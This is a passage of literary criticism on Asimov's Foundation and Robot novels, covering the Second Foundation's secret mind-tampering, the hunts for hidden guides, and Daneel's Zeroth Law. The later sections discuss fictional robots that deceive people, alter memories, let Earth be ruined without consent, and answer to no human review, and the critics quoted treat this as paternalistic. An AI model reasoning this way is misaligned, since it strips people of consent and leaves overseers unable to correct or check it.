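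Arcadia was the most delicate part of the scheme. The guardians adjusted her on Trantor soon after her birth, when she had no existing emotions or attitudes whose removal would leave a Tamper Plateau. They prepared her to believe, when the time came, that the Second Foundation was on Terminus. She will never know this, and the First Speaker remarks that she is all the better for the treatment, since it also made her precocious and intelligent. Amazing Stories' *The Foundation Trilogy Reread* rightly calls him patronising.

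The First Speaker is Preem Palver, the farmer who rescued Arcadia and carried her message, and his planet is Trantor. Seldon was a social scientist, and by "the other end" he meant the capital of the Empire, the social opposite of a weak settlement on the rim. Asimov left clues. In chapter 10 the First Speaker looks out of his window past giant structures to crowded stars, which fits the centre of the galaxy and not Terminus. In chapter 7 Arcadia lectures Anthor that the way to keep a secret is to behave as openly as usual, and she quotes Salvor Hardin's view that only a lie that isn't ashamed of itself can succeed.

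This makes the evidence against the Second Foundation rather odd, because Anthor, who presented most of it, was a Second Foundation agent. He also did the tests that cleared the others, and told them that the infiltration Kleise had found was all on the outer worlds and that Terminus might still be free of it. But the tampering was real, and Darell had learned to detect it himself years before Anthor arrived. The guardians directed an existing, correct suspicion at a false target.

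Darell was also right to distrust an easy answer. The Student estimated a chance of about 30% that Darell would suspect his daughter of being a tool. He did suspect it and gave her the best test available, but the test could not detect what the Second Foundation had done to her.

### "It feels like cheating"

The novelist Walton (2011) admires the trilogy and rereads it regularly, but in *Tampering with Historical Destiny* she says she hates the tampering with minds. She can accept that the Mule has mental powers, but she wanted the members of the Second Foundation to win through psychology and psychohistory, which they are supposed to have mastered. She says their use of mental powers "feels like cheating" and still disappoints her.

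Her complaint about storytelling is close to the hunters' moral complaint. In the early stories, the people of Terminus have to see and take the one course Seldon has left open, and they can still be proud of doing so. A mentalic can instead alter the person who has to choose. That makes the plot seem rigged rather than clever to a reader, and it means the people of Terminus can't claim the achievement as their own.

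Arcadia's clue suffers most from this. A reader who has followed her from Terminus to Trantor wants to credit her with the deduction, but she was carrying out an instruction. Walton, who loved her as a heroine at twelve, believed for years that Arcadia had found the right answer by realising that the opposite end of a spiral is its centre. Walton suspects that she had rewritten the ending in her head to make it more satisfying.

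The guardians deserve some credit as plotters, since adjusting minds is only part of their plan. They also rely on a war, a well-timed message and fifty people who went to Terminus with their minds unaltered. But the plan would fail without Arcadia. Amazing Stories describes her position as tragic and asks whether readers should cheer or mourn the Second Foundation's victory.

### How many people wanted the hunt

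Very few people on Terminus take part in the hunt. Of the five men in Darell's living room, one is an enemy agent and another, Munn, has to be talked into his mission. Anthor says the government can do nothing and may not understand the danger. Nobody organises a public campaign against the Second Foundation, and Turbor, the one man who tried to start an argument, has lost his broadcast. The government becomes hostile only much later, under Mayor Branno.

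Most people seem to expect to be rescued. In chapter 14, Darell's maid, Poli, complains about the coming war. She remembers the last one, after the Mule's death, in which her uncle died. She blames the Second Foundation for letting things go so far. She thinks it could stop Kalgan now, and since it will do so in the end anyway, it might as well act before anyone gets hurt. She wonders whether a plan with so much killing in it might be wicked, then apologises to Hari Seldon for the thought. Poli accepts having guides and wants them to intervene sooner and more often.

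The mayor is less trusting. When Darell says that the Foundation can't lose, the mayor sourly assumes he is counting on "mystical help". So neither open faith nor open hatred describes everyone. Amazing Stories describes a people torn between fear of the Second Foundation and a touching belief that it will protect them. This agrees with the First Speaker's account of their mixed feelings, but his scheme depended on those feelings, so he had a reason to describe them that way.

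The celebrations show that many people were glad to believe the Second Foundation was gone. They had just won a war without visible help, and they learned of the danger and its removal at about the same time, so their gladness is weak evidence that they would have joined a hunt. It does suggest that they had relied on the guides more from a sense of weakness than from affection.

### Darell's grievance

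In chapter 9, Darell tells the others that he stopped working with Kleise because their research was bound to show "that we were not our own masters", and he did not want to know it. He preferred to believe that the Foundation directed itself and that its ancestors had not fought for nothing. In chapter 14, he privately recalls trying to hide from the problem while his wife was alive, then finding after her death that he could live only by fighting. He thinks the enemy robbed him of "the dignity of manhood by controlling his destiny" and turned the universe into "a hateful and deadly chess game".

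The two accounts don't quite match. He had only pretended to give up the work, in case someone was watching. He carried on alone, mostly in his head, so what he tells the group is partly a cover story. But the humiliation appears in both versions, and in the second he has nobody to deceive. He also admits that the struggle is a form of sublimation that gives him, a widower, something to live for. This explains why he in particular took up the fight, but it does not make him wrong about what the guardians were doing.

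Darell would object to the Second Foundation's interventions even if every one had succeeded. He never accuses it of making life on Terminus worse, and according to Arcadia's school essay, the First Foundation is nearly as rich as it was before the Mule, and more peaceful and democratic. The synopsis in Astounding Science-Fiction says that the men hunting the Second Foundation feel that they are puppets, and that life is a mockery unless they can become masters of their own fate again.

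His complaint combines two ideas, that somebody is altering people's minds and that history has a fixed end whatever anyone does. Destroying the Second Foundation would stop the tampering, but the fixed end comes from Seldon, who has been dead for more than three centuries. Darell also relies on Seldon when it suits him. He promises the mayor victory on the strength of the Plan, with some help from courage and persistence, and he rejoices when the way to the Second Empire seems clear. It is hard to believe, then, that he mainly objects to a foreordained success. He can't bear that living people are secretly producing it by altering the minds of his fellow citizens, and perhaps his own.

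Elkins, in *Isaac Asimov's FOUNDATION Novels*, instead groups Darell with Bel Riose, an imperial general who attacks the Foundation in the previous book, as characters who resist historical inevitability. Their resistance is futile, he argues, because everything they do merely confirms the Plan. This fits Riose, whom the wider forces of the Empire defeat, better than it fits Darell. Darell lost to the guardians' fifteen years of preparation rather than to historical forces, and the guardians themselves were far from sure that the Plan would succeed.

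### The Mule, the future rulers and the prize

The hunters remember the Mule mainly as a warning, because Darell has no doubt that the Second Foundation has the same powers. Anthor calls its members both "Seldons" and "Mules". The Mule's conquest also left shame. Arcadia doesn't enjoy reading about the parts of history in which the Foundation loses, and when Munn explains that General Pritcher was not exactly a renegade, because the Mule had converted him, she replies that it is the same thing. It is a child's harsh judgment of a victim, and it is painful in hindsight because she has been serving the Second Foundation without knowing it.

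The guardians can fairly be compared with the Mule in their method, but not in their purpose. He wanted an empire for himself, while they want theirs to outlive them by centuries. But nobody on Terminus can check this. The people there know that the Second Foundation alters minds, and that the Mule, the only other person known to have done so, enslaved them.

Fear of a future ruling class plays a smaller part in the First Foundation's case than the First Speaker's argument for secrecy suggests. At their first meeting, the conspirators object to being controlled now, and none of them mentions rule by psychologists. According to the magazine's synopsis, some men of the First Foundation do dislike the thought of being "led" by those of the Second, but the synopsis also explains the guardians' aims to the reader, and the characters may not know them. Darell would presumably have been even angrier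 if he had known.

The wish to inherit the Second Empire alone appears mostly after the victory. Nobody offers it as a reason at the start, when the hunters talk about danger and self-respect. Once the fifty are in custody, Darell is pleased that the way to empire is open. The people of Terminus grew up expecting to build that empire, because Seldon's recording had promised it to their ancestors, and a hidden partner might one day claim a share. This rivalry may well have made the hunt more attractive, but it hardly justifies the hunt, particularly as the galaxy's other inhabitants never agreed to belong to anyone's empire.

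### If the guides were wholly benevolent

Darell's objection to tampering would hold even if the Second Foundation were as kind and wise as it believes. If a friend secretly arranged for every employer to hire you, you might only benefit, but you would still have reason to be angry when you found out, because you thought you had earned the jobs yourself. Adjustment is worse because the Second Foundation could also remove your anger.

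Turbor's complaint about blind faith would also still apply, and a kinder protector would only make the problem worse. The guardians agree with him on this point. Asimov Reviews notes that the Second Foundation wants the First to stop relying on it, which is one reason readers can side with both. However, Darell wants people to have real independence rather than just the feeling of it that the guardians want to give them.

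If people in the First Foundation could be sure that the Second Foundation meant well, they would no longer have reason for the fear that the Mule gave them. Their fear of being ruled by it in the future would shrink to the complaint that nobody had asked them, which is much the same as Darell's. Those who wanted the Second Empire for themselves would still want it, since that desire never depended on how the Second Foundation behaved. But people can't be sure of the Second Foundation's intentions as long as it can make them feel sure.

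None of this shows that the hunters were entitled to destroy the Second Foundation. Mind Static gives them a defence, so they could in principle have demanded an end to the adjustments, an open account of the Plan, and a public debate about who should rule. But nobody on Terminus suggests this, and Darell goes from exposing the agents to discussing exile, sterilisation or death in the same conversation.

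He could reply that a truce with mentalics is worthless if nobody can check whether they are keeping it. The device has to be switched on and hurts only mentalics, so he can't use it to find out what they have already done to somebody else. He has to rely on the brain recordings for that, and his own daughter's came back clean.

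## The Second Foundation discovers that it is being guided too

Preem Palver's deception works for about 120 years. In Asimov's *Foundation's Edge* (1982), people on both sides then grow suspicious because history has been going too well. A young politician on Terminus concludes that the Second Foundation must still exist, and a young Speaker on Trantor concludes that somebody else must be guiding it.

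The politician is Golan Trevize, a councilman of thirty-two. As the novel opens, Seldon's image has just appeared in the vault and approved the mayor's decision to keep the capital on Terminus. Everyone is delighted except Trevize, who is worried because none of Seldon's earlier recordings fitted events so exactly. In chapter 2 he argues that Seldon was completely wrong about the time of the Mule, so somebody must have put history back on course afterwards. The official account credits the Second Foundation, but it also says that Darell's group destroyed the Second Foundation in 378, and the Plan is still on target in 498. Trevize thinks the hunters missed a few dozen members, and he points out that the Mule lost everything by leaving one person uncontrolled.

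"We are not our own masters," Trevize tells a friend in chapter 1, in almost the same words Darell used. He also guesses something Darell's group never mentioned, that the Second Foundation plans to take over as "the ruling elite" once other people have built the Second Empire. He wants that place for his own descendants and would destroy the Second Foundation if he knew how, though he will later consent to Daneel's guidance.

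### Mayor Branno's lightning rod

When Trevize tries to say this in the Council, Mayor Harla Branno has him arrested for treason, and no other councillor protests. Her security chief, Liono Kodell, records an interview with him and switches off the machine whenever he starts to give reasons. The edited recording will make him sound as if he believes in the Plan.

That night Branno comes to Trevize's house and admits that she agrees with him. She has kept quiet because the Second Foundation, if it exists, needs secrecy above all and would have to get rid of anyone who announced its existence. She exiles Trevize in a very advanced ship with Janov Pelorat, a historian who wants to find Earth, humanity's forgotten first planet. Pelorat's search is a cover for Trevize's real orders, which are to find the Second Foundation.

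Branno does not expect Trevize to survive. She tells Kodell that he is a "lightning rod" who will draw the Second Foundation's attention away from Terminus and perhaps make it reveal itself. She also sends Munn Li Compor, the friend who informed on Trevize, to follow him. She keeps Compor's wife as a hostage and hides a tracking device on his ship.

Meanwhile Branno is preparing to fight. Palver had expected the First Foundation to forget Mind Static within a century, but its government has gone on improving the device in secret. Branno tells Trevize that one of these devices is shielding his house. As soon as she is outside, she tells Kodell that she was bluffing, because mentalics would notice a spot they could not see into and realize that the shield exists. She is saving it until she can use it at full strength.

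Her reasons appear in chapter 14. She governs about a third of the galaxy and thinks her fleet could take the rest, but she is sure she would fail if she tried, because the Second Foundation will hold history to Seldon's thousand years. She feels like someone at the controls of a ship that others are steering. She even envies the mayor who lost Terminus to the Mule, since he had "at least, collapsed". She shares Darell's grievance, but she also has an army and wants to be remembered.

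Branno treats her own citizens somewhat as the guardians do. She forbids officials to question the Plan while she prepares to abandon it, and the public knows nothing about the guardians or her campaign against them.

### A Plan with too few errors

On Trantor, Stor Gendibal, who is thirty and the newest of the twelve Speakers, asks for a private audience with the First Speaker, Quindor Shandess. He begins, in chapter 5, by saying that the Seldon Plan is meaningless. Shandess responds by projecting the whole Plan onto the walls, with Seldon's equations in black, the Speakers' amendments in red and departures from the Plan in blue. Blue fills the projection at the time of the Mule and takes a century to disappear. There is almost none in the most recent 120 years, and Shandess takes this as proof that the Plan has no flaw.

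Gendibal replies, "Its lack of flaw is its flaw." A statistical science should always leave some error, which the Second Foundation can correct only after it appears. Gendibal calculates that the Second Foundation's methods had only a microscopic chance of removing every deviation.

Coin tosses illustrate why a perfect record is suspicious. A fair coin tossed 100 times gives exactly 50 heads about 8% of the time. The odds against exactly 50 heads in each of twelve such runs are roughly 15 trillion to one, so anyone who saw this would suspect that somebody was turning the coins over.

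Shandess thinks that either there are deviations nobody has noticed or the calculation is wrong. Gendibal suggests instead that some group may have a finer psychohistory that can predict small groups and perhaps individuals, and may be using it to keep the Plan on course. No Speaker has such a method, so the group must be outside the Second Foundation. Shandess calls its members the Anti-Mules because they override the Plan as the Mule did, but do so to perfect it.

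Trevize had reasoned in much the same way but stopped at the Second Foundation. He was right that it had survived, though on Gendibal's figures its survival can't explain why the Plan is running so well. Gendibal admits that he can't formally prove that the Anti-Mules exist. His argument also depends on knowing how much error to expect, and a subtle mistake in that estimate would produce the same puzzle.

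### Sura Novi's mind

Gendibal gets the evidence he needs from the Hamish, the farmers who have lived on Trantor since the city fell. They unknowingly hide the Second Foundation and normally avoid "scholars". In chapter 7, a group of them stops Gendibal on his way to a meeting of the Speakers and threatens to beat him. He tries to calm their leader with light mental touches and finds the man's emotions fixed, as if another mind had set them. A farmwoman called Sura Novi steps in and shames the men into letting him go.

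Gendibal arrives late and furious. He accuses someone in the room of attempted murder and demands a mental examination of the entire Second Foundation, Speakers included. When he asks who accepts his mathematics, only Shandess supports him. The others soon impeach him by ten votes to one, and Shandess warns him that they will certainly convict.

The formal charge concerns his accusations, not his theory. He had accused his colleagues without evidence, and he later apologises for it. But the Speakers had his calculations in front of them and could have checked them. Wimmer and Wilkins complain in *Foundation's Edge by Isaac Asimov* that the Speakers, supposed masters of the human mind, behaved poorly by disregarding the mathematics.

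Novi turns up at the university the next day, hoping to become a scholar. Gendibal thinks this absurd. He considers making her content to be a farmer's wife, and some farmer content to marry her, which would be illegal but, he feels, "a kindness". While looking for the right place to give her mind a tiny push, he finds proof of the hidden guides. Somebody has already adjusted her mind, moving one strand out of line without disturbing anything around it.

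At Gendibal's trial in chapter 10, Novi testifies that the leader of the farmers had felt as though he were standing to one side and watching himself, and that she had felt "driven" to interfere. The Speakers then enter her mind one at a time and find a change too delicate for any of them to have made. Gendibal says that he couldn't have made it either, and that if he could, he would hardly need to plead with them. The case against him collapses. His chief rival, Delora Delarmi, congratulates him warmly and proposes that he go after Trevize himself, which will keep him away from Trantor. She suggests that he take Novi, partly to make him look ridiculous. He agrees because he thinks that any tampering will show in Novi's simple mind before it shows in his.

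### The stand-off near Gaia

Trevize's search leads him to Gaia, a planet whose people, animals, plants and rocks share one consciousness. Gendibal follows him there with help from Compor, who has been a Second Foundation agent all along. Near the planet he meets Branno, who is commanding a warship. Her shield holds off his mental powers, and neither can defeat the other. Then Novi reveals that she is an agent of Gaia and joins the struggle, leaving all three deadlocked.

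Gendibal had brought her along to detect the Anti-Mules, but she was one of them. During the hunt on Terminus, an agent of the Second Foundation had likewise presented the best evidence that it existed. Gaia presumably had a similar reason to let Gendibal make his discovery, since it wanted him at the stand-off. It had arranged the stand-off so that Trevize, whose intuition it trusted, could decide whether the First Foundation, the Second Foundation or Gaia would shape the galaxy's future.

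According to TV Tropes, a website written by fans, Gaia worked through the Second Foundation to make the First send Trevize out in his special ship. If so, Branno's plan to use him as a lightning rod was partly somebody else's idea. The claim fits chapter 14, where Trevize lists the coincidences that have brought him towards Gaia and decides that somebody is manoeuvring him.

After Trevize chooses Gaia, Gaia changes the memories of Branno and Gendibal, and each goes home believing that they have won a small victory and that no such planet exists. Mark Rosenfelder remarks in his second essay on the series, *Forward and Backward with the Foundation*, that this is the second time a lesser Foundation ends a story by forgetting its controllers. Palver had left Terminus with evidence that a sufficiently suspicious person could go on questioning, but Gaia leaves Branno and Gendibal with none.

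### Guides who object to being guided

Before she exiles Trevize, Branno asks him why they shouldn't gratefully accept the Second Foundation's help. He answers that the guides are working for themselves and will take over at the end. Gendibal makes the same argument about the Anti-Mules, who are keeping the galaxy on Seldon's path. He tells Shandess in chapter 5 that the Second Foundation supports the Plan because its own successors will make the decisions in the Second Empire. Another group that does the work better "cannot be planning to leave the decision-making to us". When Delarmi asks at the trial why the Anti-Mules are dangerous if they are protecting the Plan, Gendibal asks whether she takes them for "cosmic altruists", and the Speakers laugh.

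The Second Foundationers resent being guided in secret, though they think of themselves as humanity's secret benefactors. Rosenfelder calls their dislike of being used "very human" and observes that they never ask how they might look to outsiders. Wimmer and Wilkins find it remarkable that Gendibal dares to object to exactly what the Second Foundation intends to do. They see no sign that the Anti-Mules mean harm, and blame much of the alarm on Gendibal's ambition. He had announced at fifteen that he would be First Speaker before he was forty, and he needed a great discovery. But ambition explains his persistence better than it explains the other Speakers' agreement. Most of them disliked him and had been about to convict him, but once they had seen Novi's mind, none of them suggested welcoming the help.

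Rosenfelder's broader explanation is that the Second Foundation sees itself as a ruling class, defined by power, and no longer as a scientific community. Chapter 5 gives good evidence for this when Shandess, dozing in the sun, imagines a loosely federated Second Empire, guided always by "the hidden men and women of the Second Foundation". In the earlier book, the Student had said that the Plan would prepare mankind to accept psychologists as its leaders, but Shandess seems to expect them to stay hidden. Delarmi also says "They don't exist!" of the Hamish, whose farms protect her.

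The contrast is a little too sharp, since Gendibal makes his discovery through mathematics and the Speakers yield to evidence. But in their debates, the Speakers are far more interested in who the Anti-Mules are and what they want than in learning a science better than their own. Rosenfelder says this ruling class is "trumped twice", first by Gaia and then by the robots, since it turns out that Daneel created Gaia. He counts three superhuman powers keeping the Plan on course, and uses this to add to his earlier case against Seldon's science.

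Gendibal could say that he objects only to guides whose purpose he doesn't know. He does ask what kind of empire the Anti-Mules are sweeping everyone into. The question is sensible, because the Speakers know that their own predecessors foresaw the sack of Trantor, a city of forty-five billion people, and let it happen. Those predecessors could find no way to save both the city and the Second Empire, though Gendibal suspects that they mainly wanted to be free of the old Empire's officials. Another group devoted to the same Plan might be just as willing to sacrifice the Second Foundation.

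Still, his first complaint was that somebody else would make the decisions, which would be true however kind they were. In chapter 8 he promises a "counterattack" before he has learned anything about the Anti-Mules' aims. And if their unknown motive were his only objection, the same objection would justify Darell, since the Second Foundation took great care to hide its aims from Terminus.

The Speakers might defend their secret guidance of Terminus by saying that they are experts and its people are not. By that reasoning, they ought to submit to the Anti-Mules, whom Gendibal has just shown to be better at psychohistory than they are, but none of them considers it. They might conceivably have done so if they had learned what Gaia was and had time to think it over, but Gaia wiped the knowledge from the one Speaker who had it.

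## Daneel's case: a robot's duty to humanity as a whole

The Speakers never learn that a robot, R. Daneel Olivaw, created Gaia, or that he began to influence human history thousands of years before the Galactic Empire. Daneel started as a detective's partner, with no plan to guide anyone. In *Robots and Empire* (Asimov, 1985), thinking hard about the rules built into his brain leads him to conclude that he has a duty to humanity as a whole. Asimov called him "the real hero of the series" in his memoirs.

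### A law with too narrow a scope

Elijah Baley has been dead for about 160 years when the novel opens. Earth's people have left their enclosed cities to settle new planets, and these Settlers now outnumber the Spacers, whose societies are fading. Kelden Amadiro, a Spacer roboticist, wants to stop them by destroying Earth, which the Settlers revere. His assistant Levular Mandamus has a weapon, the nuclear intensifier, which speeds up natural radioactive decay in Earth's crust.

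Daneel investigates with Giskard, another robot from the same household. Giskard looks primitive beside him, with a metal body and dimly glowing red eyes, but he can secretly read and alter minds. Baley discovered this in *The Robots of Dawn* (1983) and kept quiet about it. He told Gladia, the Spacer woman he loved, to take Giskard as her adviser, but would not say why.

Giskard steered history well before he or Daneel had a theory to justify it. According to Fandom's *R. Giskard Reventlov*, he used his powers to encourage the mass emigration from Earth that his owner favoured. On a visit to Earth, he also reprogrammed some of the robots there to make officials friendlier to colonisation.

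The two robots need a theory now because the First Law protects Amadiro as it protects everyone else, but they can hardly discuss the problem. The Laws shape how their brains work, so a thought that leads away from the First Law can leave a robot unable to speak or move. *Isaac Asimov thought originally* (2012) quotes a conversation in which Daneel starts to suggest that robots might change the Laws, but breaks off in the middle of the word "modify". Giskard faintly tells him to go no further, and Daneel agrees, with a slight hum in his voice.

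Daneel got the idea from a visit to the planet Solaria. Robots there attacked visitors without breaking the First Law, because their builders had taught them that only people with a Solarian accent were human. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, quotes the worrying inference that the Laws may be "whatever those who design robots define them to be". Daneel and Giskard decide to count every member of *Homo sapiens* as human, but if people can narrow the First Law by redefining "human", a robot may be able to widen it the same way.

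### What Baley said about the tapestry

Daneel's new law, which extends a robot's duty to humanity as a whole, comes from his memory of Baley's deathbed speech. Fandomania's *The Fourth Robot Novel* quotes the speech and makes this connection. Baley says that no individual death is important, because each person's work becomes part of the totality of human lives, past, present and future. He compares this totality to a tapestry that has been growing for tens of thousands of years, and asks Daneel to keep his mind on it and "not let the trailing off of a single thread affect you".

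Baley was comforting Daneel, his friend, by telling him how to bear a death that nobody could prevent. He said nothing about which deaths a robot might permit. He sent Daneel away before the end because watching a human being die can damage a robot. Fandomania's reviewer concludes that people should learn to understand one another so that they don't cut threads out of the tapestry, which is almost the opposite of the lesson Daneel draws.

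In chapter 14 ("The Duel"), Daneel confronts Vasilia Aliena, a roboticist who unknowingly gave Giskard his mental powers when she was a girl and now wants him back. Daneel tells her he has concluded that humanity as a whole is more important than a single human being. There is therefore a law above the First Law, and this higher law forbids a robot to injure humanity or, by doing nothing, to let it be harmed. He calls it the Zeroth Law, and it takes precedence over the other three.

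The robots never lay out the whole argument in one place. Assembled from their conversations and from what Daneel does later, it goes like this:

1. A robot must not harm people, or stand by while they come to harm.
2. Each person belongs to humanity, which outlasts any of its members.
3. Some dangers threaten humanity as a whole, and a robot that may never harm an individual cannot always prevent them. Protecting humanity must therefore come first.
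4. A robot able to prevent such harm is obliged to act.
5. To know what harms humanity, the robot needs a science of human affairs.
6. People weaken when robots openly look after them, so the robot must work out of sight.

The last step in Daneel's case draws on the Spacer worlds, where people who have robots to do everything for them have lost their drive. The Settlers, who allow no robots on their planets, are thriving.

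The Zeroth Law gives Daneel a permanent duty because it forbids him to let humanity come to harm through inaction. He could obey a ban on injuring humanity by retiring, but the inaction clause also puts him at fault for every disaster that he could have prevented and did not, and a mind-reading robot who lives for thousands of years could prevent a great many.

Asimov's robots had sometimes hurt one person to save several. Clarke quotes a later story's explanation that robots would take too long to judge people's talents or usefulness, "so we go by numbers". But those robots counted only living people in immediate danger. Baley's tapestry includes lives "to come", so under the Zeroth Law a robot may injure the living for the sake of people who don't exist yet.

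### Can anyone point to humanity?

Vasilia immediately objects that humanity is only an abstraction. You can injure a particular person and see the injury, she says, but "can you point to humanity?" This is the best objection in the book, but she never presses it because Giskard ends their quarrel by making her forget that he can read minds.

Daneel answers it later, to Giskard. On Earth, Giskard can sense the hum of the whole population's mental activity. Daneel reasons that all the people in the galaxy must produce a similar hum, which would make humanity something a telepath could point to. Clarke suspects that robots who learn to reason about abstractions will become adept at sophistry. I agree with Daneel that a telepath might well sense humanity as a real thing, but he could not learn from the hum whether what he does today will make people better off in a thousand years.

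Giskard is not satisfied either, saying that the First Law deals with "specific individuals and certainties", whereas the Zeroth Law deals with "vague groups and probabilities". Clarke considers this poetic licence, since a robot protecting one person also has to estimate risks, but he agrees that the estimates are far harder for groups. Mistakes are also harder to discover. A robot who pulls a child out of the road too roughly will soon see the bruises, but one who misjudges the interests of humanity may not find out for centuries, and he can never see how history would have gone without his interference.

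### The slow death of Earth

In the last chapter ("Alone"), the robots catch Amadiro and Mandamus at the old nuclear power station on Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Amadiro wants to make Earth radioactive within years, and Giskard alters his brain to stop him. Mandamus then says he meant the process to take many decades. Giskard lets him set the machine to that slower pace, then removes Mandamus's memory of doing so.

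Daneel and Giskard had come to save Earth, but Giskard has allowed its ruin. He explains to Daneel that the Settlers are too attached to the old planet. In a passage quoted in Spanish on Goodreads' *Robots and Empire Quotes*, he predicts that once they have no Earth to look back to as a god, they will spread through the galaxy ever faster and found a Galactic Empire. He thinks he and Daneel had to make this possible.

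Simple arithmetic would support Giskard's choice, but we should be suspicious of it because it would also support far worse ones. The Empire at its height has nearly a quintillion people, or about 125 million for each of the eight billion on Earth in Baley's time. A robot who considered only the number of people would kill everyone on Earth for a one in 100 million chance of creating that Empire. Giskard's choice is much milder, because people have decades in which to leave. But they lose their home without being asked, and most of them will never know that anyone made the decision.

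Such calculations don't reassure Giskard. He has harmed human beings for a benefit he cannot be sure of, and the uncertainty destroys his brain. In another passage on Goodreads, from earlier in the novel, a robot describes how doubt affects a machine governed by the Laws: "the further removed from certainty I am, the nearer I am to ill being". Before Giskard stops functioning, he shows Daneel how to rearrange his own brain so that Daneel can read and alter minds. Quotewise's *Daneel rose. He was alone* quotes the novel's ending, which leaves Daneel "alone - and with a Galaxy to care for".

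Chatterjee, in *Artificial intelligence*, a thesis on the robot novels, argues that suffering and empathy sustain a robot's selfhood in *Robots and Empire*. Giskard's death makes him more sympathetic than most of the saga's hidden guides. He dies because he doesn't know whether he was right, whereas the First Speaker who sacrificed Tazenda carried on despite feeling something like horror at himself.

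Giskard's death is a seriously flawed safeguard, though, for the people he guided. It comes too late, since Earth is already becoming radioactive, and it removes the robot who doubted the decision while leaving his powers to Daneel, who can live with it. Asimov implies that Daneel's long closeness to human beings lets him adapt to the Zeroth Law with less danger to himself. That may be so, but being less vulnerable to doubt also leaves Daneel free to do more.

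### Psychohistory as the missing measure

Giskard had already seen a possible way to reduce the uncertainty. On Baleyworld, a Settler planet, he faced thousands of people at once for the first time, during a speech by Gladia. He noticed that a crowd is easier to predict than one person, because "emotions are few and reasons many". He suggested this might be the first law of psychohistory. He and Daneel hoped for a complete set of such laws, the Laws of Humanics, which would describe human behaviour as the Three Laws describe a robot's. A robot who knew them could calculate an action's effect on humanity instead of guessing.

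In the merged saga, psychohistory begins as an aid for robots who are trying to obey their own rules. Seldon develops it some twenty thousand years later, so if Daneel's argument needs such a science, he spends nearly all of his career without it. Giskard admitted that even with his powers, his knowledge was patchy: "I remain ignorant except where circumstance helps me". Daneel could answer that doing nothing would also have been a choice made in ignorance. This is a fair defence of stopping an obvious catastrophe such as Amadiro's, but a much weaker defence of managing an entire civilisation.

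Psychohistory can give the probability that an empire will form, but somebody still has to decide whether people are better off in one. Giskard assumes that humanity does well when it expands. Another exchange from the novel, quoted on Goodreads, starts from a similar assumption: "Changelessness is decay." Nobody consulted the people on Earth, many of whom might have disagreed.

Gaia is Daneel's other answer to Vasilia. He later explains to Trevize on the Moon that if all human beings shared one consciousness, humanity would be a single organism, and a robot could point to it and see when it was hurt. *Isaac Asimov thought originally* describes a collective organism whose members value it above themselves because they have absorbed the ethos of the Laws of Robotics. On this reading, the law does not fit humanity as it is, so Daneel has founded a form of humanity to which a robot can apply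 it.

### How Daneel recruits Seldon

Giskard's prediction comes true, and Daneel helps the Empire form and then hold together. By the time of *Prelude to Foundation* (1988), he is on Trantor as Eto Demerzel, First Minister to Emperor Cleon I, and the Empire is failing. Hari Seldon, a young mathematician from a provincial world, shows at a conference there that psychohistory is possible in theory, but he sees no way to make it work in practice. Cleon still hopes to use him as a prophet.

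In *Prelude to Foundation*, a journalist named Chetter Hummin warns Seldon that Demerzel is after him. Hummin hides Seldon in one part of Trantor after another, and persuades him that the Empire is dying and that only a working psychohistory can help. When Hummin holds him to his promise to develop his ideas, Seldon replies that he promised only to try, and privately compares this to promising to make "a rope out of sand". Hummin also finds him a protector, the historian Dors Venabili, whom Seldon later marries.

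Seldon spends most of the novel fleeing Demerzel with Hummin's help, but both men are Daneel in disguise. The name Chetter Hummin is a pun on "cheater" and "human". Dors is also one of Daneel's robots.

The journey does help Seldon, who realises as he moves between Trantor's very different sectors that he can develop psychohistory by studying this one complicated world instead of the Empire's twenty-five million. But Daneel could have given him a quiet office and explained the problem honestly. Instead, he chose to frighten Seldon with a false story, and Seldon based the most important decision of his life on it.

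### What Seldon does when he finds out

Seldon works out Hummin's identity himself. He has heard old legends about a robot that looked like a man, and he has noticed how easily Hummin gets people to do what he wants. In the final chapter ("Dors"), he confronts Hummin, who admits that he is R. Daneel Olivaw.

This is a real exposure, more than four centuries before the hunt on Terminus, and no hostility follows. Seldon accepts Daneel's account, continues with psychohistory and keeps the secret for the rest of his life, even from Yugo Amaryl, his closest collaborator. Amaryl is giving his life to psychohistory without knowing that Daneel wanted it. In the opening pages of *Forward the Foundation* (1993; published in Portuguese by Saída de Emergência as *Origens da Fundacao*, 2024), he complains that nobody he respects, apart from Seldon, thinks well of Demerzel, and Seldon only smiles.

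Seldon soon helps to protect Daneel's secret. In the first part of *Forward the Foundation*, a demagogue called Laskin Joranum is trying to bring Demerzel down. Seldon has his adopted son tell Joranum that the First Minister is a robot, and Joranum makes the charge in public. Demerzel responds by laughing, which everyone believes a robot cannot do, and Joranum is discredited. The charge was true, but Seldon's plan ensures that nobody will believe it. Daneel then gives up his office, and Seldon succeeds him as First Minister. Many years later, Daneel attends Seldon's funeral as a mourner.

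Seldon has good reasons to forgive the deception. Daneel took Seldon's mathematics seriously when Seldon thought it useless, gave him work he came to love, and treated him as a partner once he knew the truth. But Daneel can alter minds, and Seldon trusted him as Hummin long before learning this. Perhaps Daneel never needed to adjust him, but Seldon can't check, and his loyalty would look the same either way. Seldon also learns from Daneel how to guide people by deceiving them, and later does this to his own followers when he provokes their exile to Terminus.

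### Harm, deceit and nobody to answer to

David Langford, reviewing *Robots and Empire* for the magazine *White Dwarf*, thought the Zeroth Law amounted to saying that the end justifies the means, and was surprised that Asimov did not seem even mildly worried. This is a little harsh, since the first robot to act on the law in the novel dies as a result. But Asimov had already raised the danger in earlier stories. Clarke recalls Baley's cynical version of the First Law, in which a robot must not hurt a human being unless it can find a way to prove that the harm is for that person's ultimate good. The Zeroth Law is even looser, because the harm no longer has to be for that person's own good.

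The change also affects who is in charge. Clarke observes that the robots adopt the law because they think they can handle the problems it raises better than anyone else, and he expects such robots to become paternalistic. He also points out that in a democracy even the most senior decision-maker is subject to review by someone else. Nobody reviews Daneel's decisions. Under the Second Law any human could in principle order him to explain himself, but his disguise keeps people from knowing he is a robot, so they would not think to try. If someone did find out, Daneel could refuse the order for humanity's sake or erase the person's memory, as Giskard did with Vasilia. Clarke notes that a robot could even consider erasing the memory a kindness, since knowing about mind-reading robots would alarm people.

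Members of the Second Foundation check one another's mathematics, but after losing Giskard, Daneel has no equal to tell him that he is wrong. The robots who work with him follow his lead.

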